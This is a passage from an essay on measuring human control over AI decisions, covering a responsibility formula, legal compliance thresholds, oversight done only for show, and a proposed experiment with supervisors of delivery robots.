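where H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's action, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's recommendation. By "responsibility" Douer and Meyer mean a causal contribution, not blame.

Suppose software recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the rest, and an official follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. Without the recommendation, the official's decision is as uncertain to us as a coin toss, so H(X) is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the official's share is 47 per cent. The share would be 0 if the official always followed the software, and 100 per cent if the official's decisions were unrelated to its advice.

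A lucky result can't raise this score, because the formula does not include results. But an official who decided by tossing a coin would get 100 per cent. One who studied every file carefully and reached the same conclusion as the software each time would get 0, the same as someone who never opened a file. The formula measures how much the person adds to the machine's output, which is only part of what most people mean by control. It also ignores time and assumes full knowledge of what the person and the machine can do.

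### Laws that need a yes or no

Researchers tend to treat control as a matter of degree, but a court has to decide whether a company complied. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards for human oversight, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterwards justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

However, the law often sets a threshold on something continuous. A legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol works, even though not everyone becomes dangerous at exactly that level, because there is a reason to set it roughly there and the test gives nearly the same reading whoever carries it out. An overall score for control does not yet meet either requirement, but some of its components could. A regulator could require that operators get at least as much time as nearly all trained people need, or that they catch a certain share of the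 serious errors in a test.

Small measurement errors matter most near a cutoff. In many US states, for example, an injured person whose share of the fault reaches about half gets no compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies how mock jurors respond to such "liability cliffs" in cases involving AI. A regulator could reduce the problem by treating results close to the cutoff as a reason for more testing instead of an automatic pass or fail.

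### Targets that people meet for show

Once a company must score well on a measure to sell its system, it has a reason to improve the score without improving control. Langer and colleagues imagine a checklist based on the EU's AI Act, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI too much. A company could satisfy every item even if its overseer never caught a mistake.

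Job titles and diagrams are even easier to supply. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a human as in, on or next to "the loop" does little to explain who controls what. Felt responsibility would also be easy to manipulate. The drone experiment suggests that a designer might raise it by offering a second action, even if neither action could help. Faas and colleagues call such options *pseudo-choices* and think they should not satisfy the law.

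The best defence against oversight that exists only for show is to test the oversight itself. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. Langer and colleagues suggest studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and make accurate corrections. A company would find it hard to fake a pass, because its overseers would have to catch the errors.

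Such tests are expensive and need people trained in psychology or a similar field. Someone may have to repeat them whenever the software or the staff changes. Overseers could also learn to recognise planted errors, as airport screeners might learn to recognise test bags. An outside tester should therefore vary the errors, mix them with correct outputs so that overseers can't pass by rejecting everything, and not announce when the test will happen.

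### A study to validate the measures

Researchers can test a measure of control by changing conditions that nearly everyone agrees a person needs for control and seeing whether the measure changes too. This test is indirect, because they cannot compare the measure with the true amount of control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a theory that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An experimenter can set the first two quite precisely by varying the overseer's authority and information, and can also vary how much time the overseer has to use them.

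The supervisor of delivery robots would be a suitable subject. In a simulation, robots sometimes block an ambulance, and participants have to clear the way. The researchers would vary three things:

- time: half as long as people need to respond, just long enough, or twice as long (a pilot study would establish how long they need);
- information: an alert alone, an alert with a camera image, or both of these and a display of what the robot has detected;
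- authority: the participant can only report the problem, can stop or move the robot after a colleague agrees, or can do so directly.

This gives 27 combinations, and each participant could work through several of them. The researchers would collect the measures they wanted to compare, such as ratings of control and responsibility, answers to questions about the situation, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They would also show recordings to other people and ask whom they blame. Before starting, they would publish what a valid measure of the supervisor's control should do.

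| Change | What a measure of the supervisor's control should do |
|---|---|
| More time, with good information and full authority | Rise, then level off once there is enough time |
| More time, but no authority to move the robot | Stay low |
| An extra button that has no effect | Stay the same |
| A robot that makes fewer mistakes, with the supervisor's powers unchanged | Stay the same |
| A patient who survives by chance | Stay the same |

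The second row would also test the cascade approach's rule that the weakest component limits the whole. If extra time made no difference to people without authority, the rule would be sound and an average of the three components would be misleading. The fourth row applies only to measures of the supervisor's power to intervene, because a measure of tracking should rise if the robot gets better at making way for ambulances.

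The closest published work is Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). They asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors and judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classified the item as defective. One machine was right 69 per cent of the time and another 87 per cent. Douer and Meyer set the students' own ability to the same two levels by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each student made 100 decisions with each machine and learned after each decision whether it was correct.

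The researchers used a formula to predict how much an ideal inspector would contribute. They then compared this prediction with what the students did and how the students rated their own contribution.

| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Predicted share | Measured share | Student's own rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
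| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured shares and the ratings both moved in the predicted directions. Across these four groups and two from a second experiment, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured shares, and 0.94 between measured shares and ratings. These correlations are strong, but they come from only six averages, and a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far off. For example, students with low ability contributed 46 per cent with the better machine when they should have contributed 12. They overestimated themselves and would have done better by following the light every time, so their larger share was not an improvement.

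The ratings followed people's real contribution more closely here than in the drone experiment, perhaps because the students had 100 chances to learn how much they added. The questions also differed, asking how far the students had relied on the machine rather than whether they felt responsible. Further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good students thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. The two usually went together in this task, so a study that varied them separately might find a weaker link between ratings and contribution.

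In their second experiment, with 30 students, Douer and Meyer ran a small test of whether scores are comparable across machines. They replaced the weaker machine with an accurate one that raised many more false alarms. For students with low ability, their formula predicted similar shares for the two machines, 73 per cent with the new one and 69 per cent with the weaker one. The measured shares were also fairly close, at 85 and 77 per cent. A given score therefore meant much the same thing for both machines, though the experiment used only a single task with rectangles.

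Neither experiment varied time or authority. Researchers could extend the test to a second domain by repeating the robot study with nurses who oversee triage software, setting the time limits by how long nurses need. If a measure rose and fell by similar amounts in both studies, they would have some reason to compare its scores across the two jobs. Otherwise, they could still use it within each job. Even if a measure passed in both domains, that would show only that it captures a person's ability to intervene. A hospital could not use it to learn whether its patients had a say in their treatment, because neither study would have varied that.
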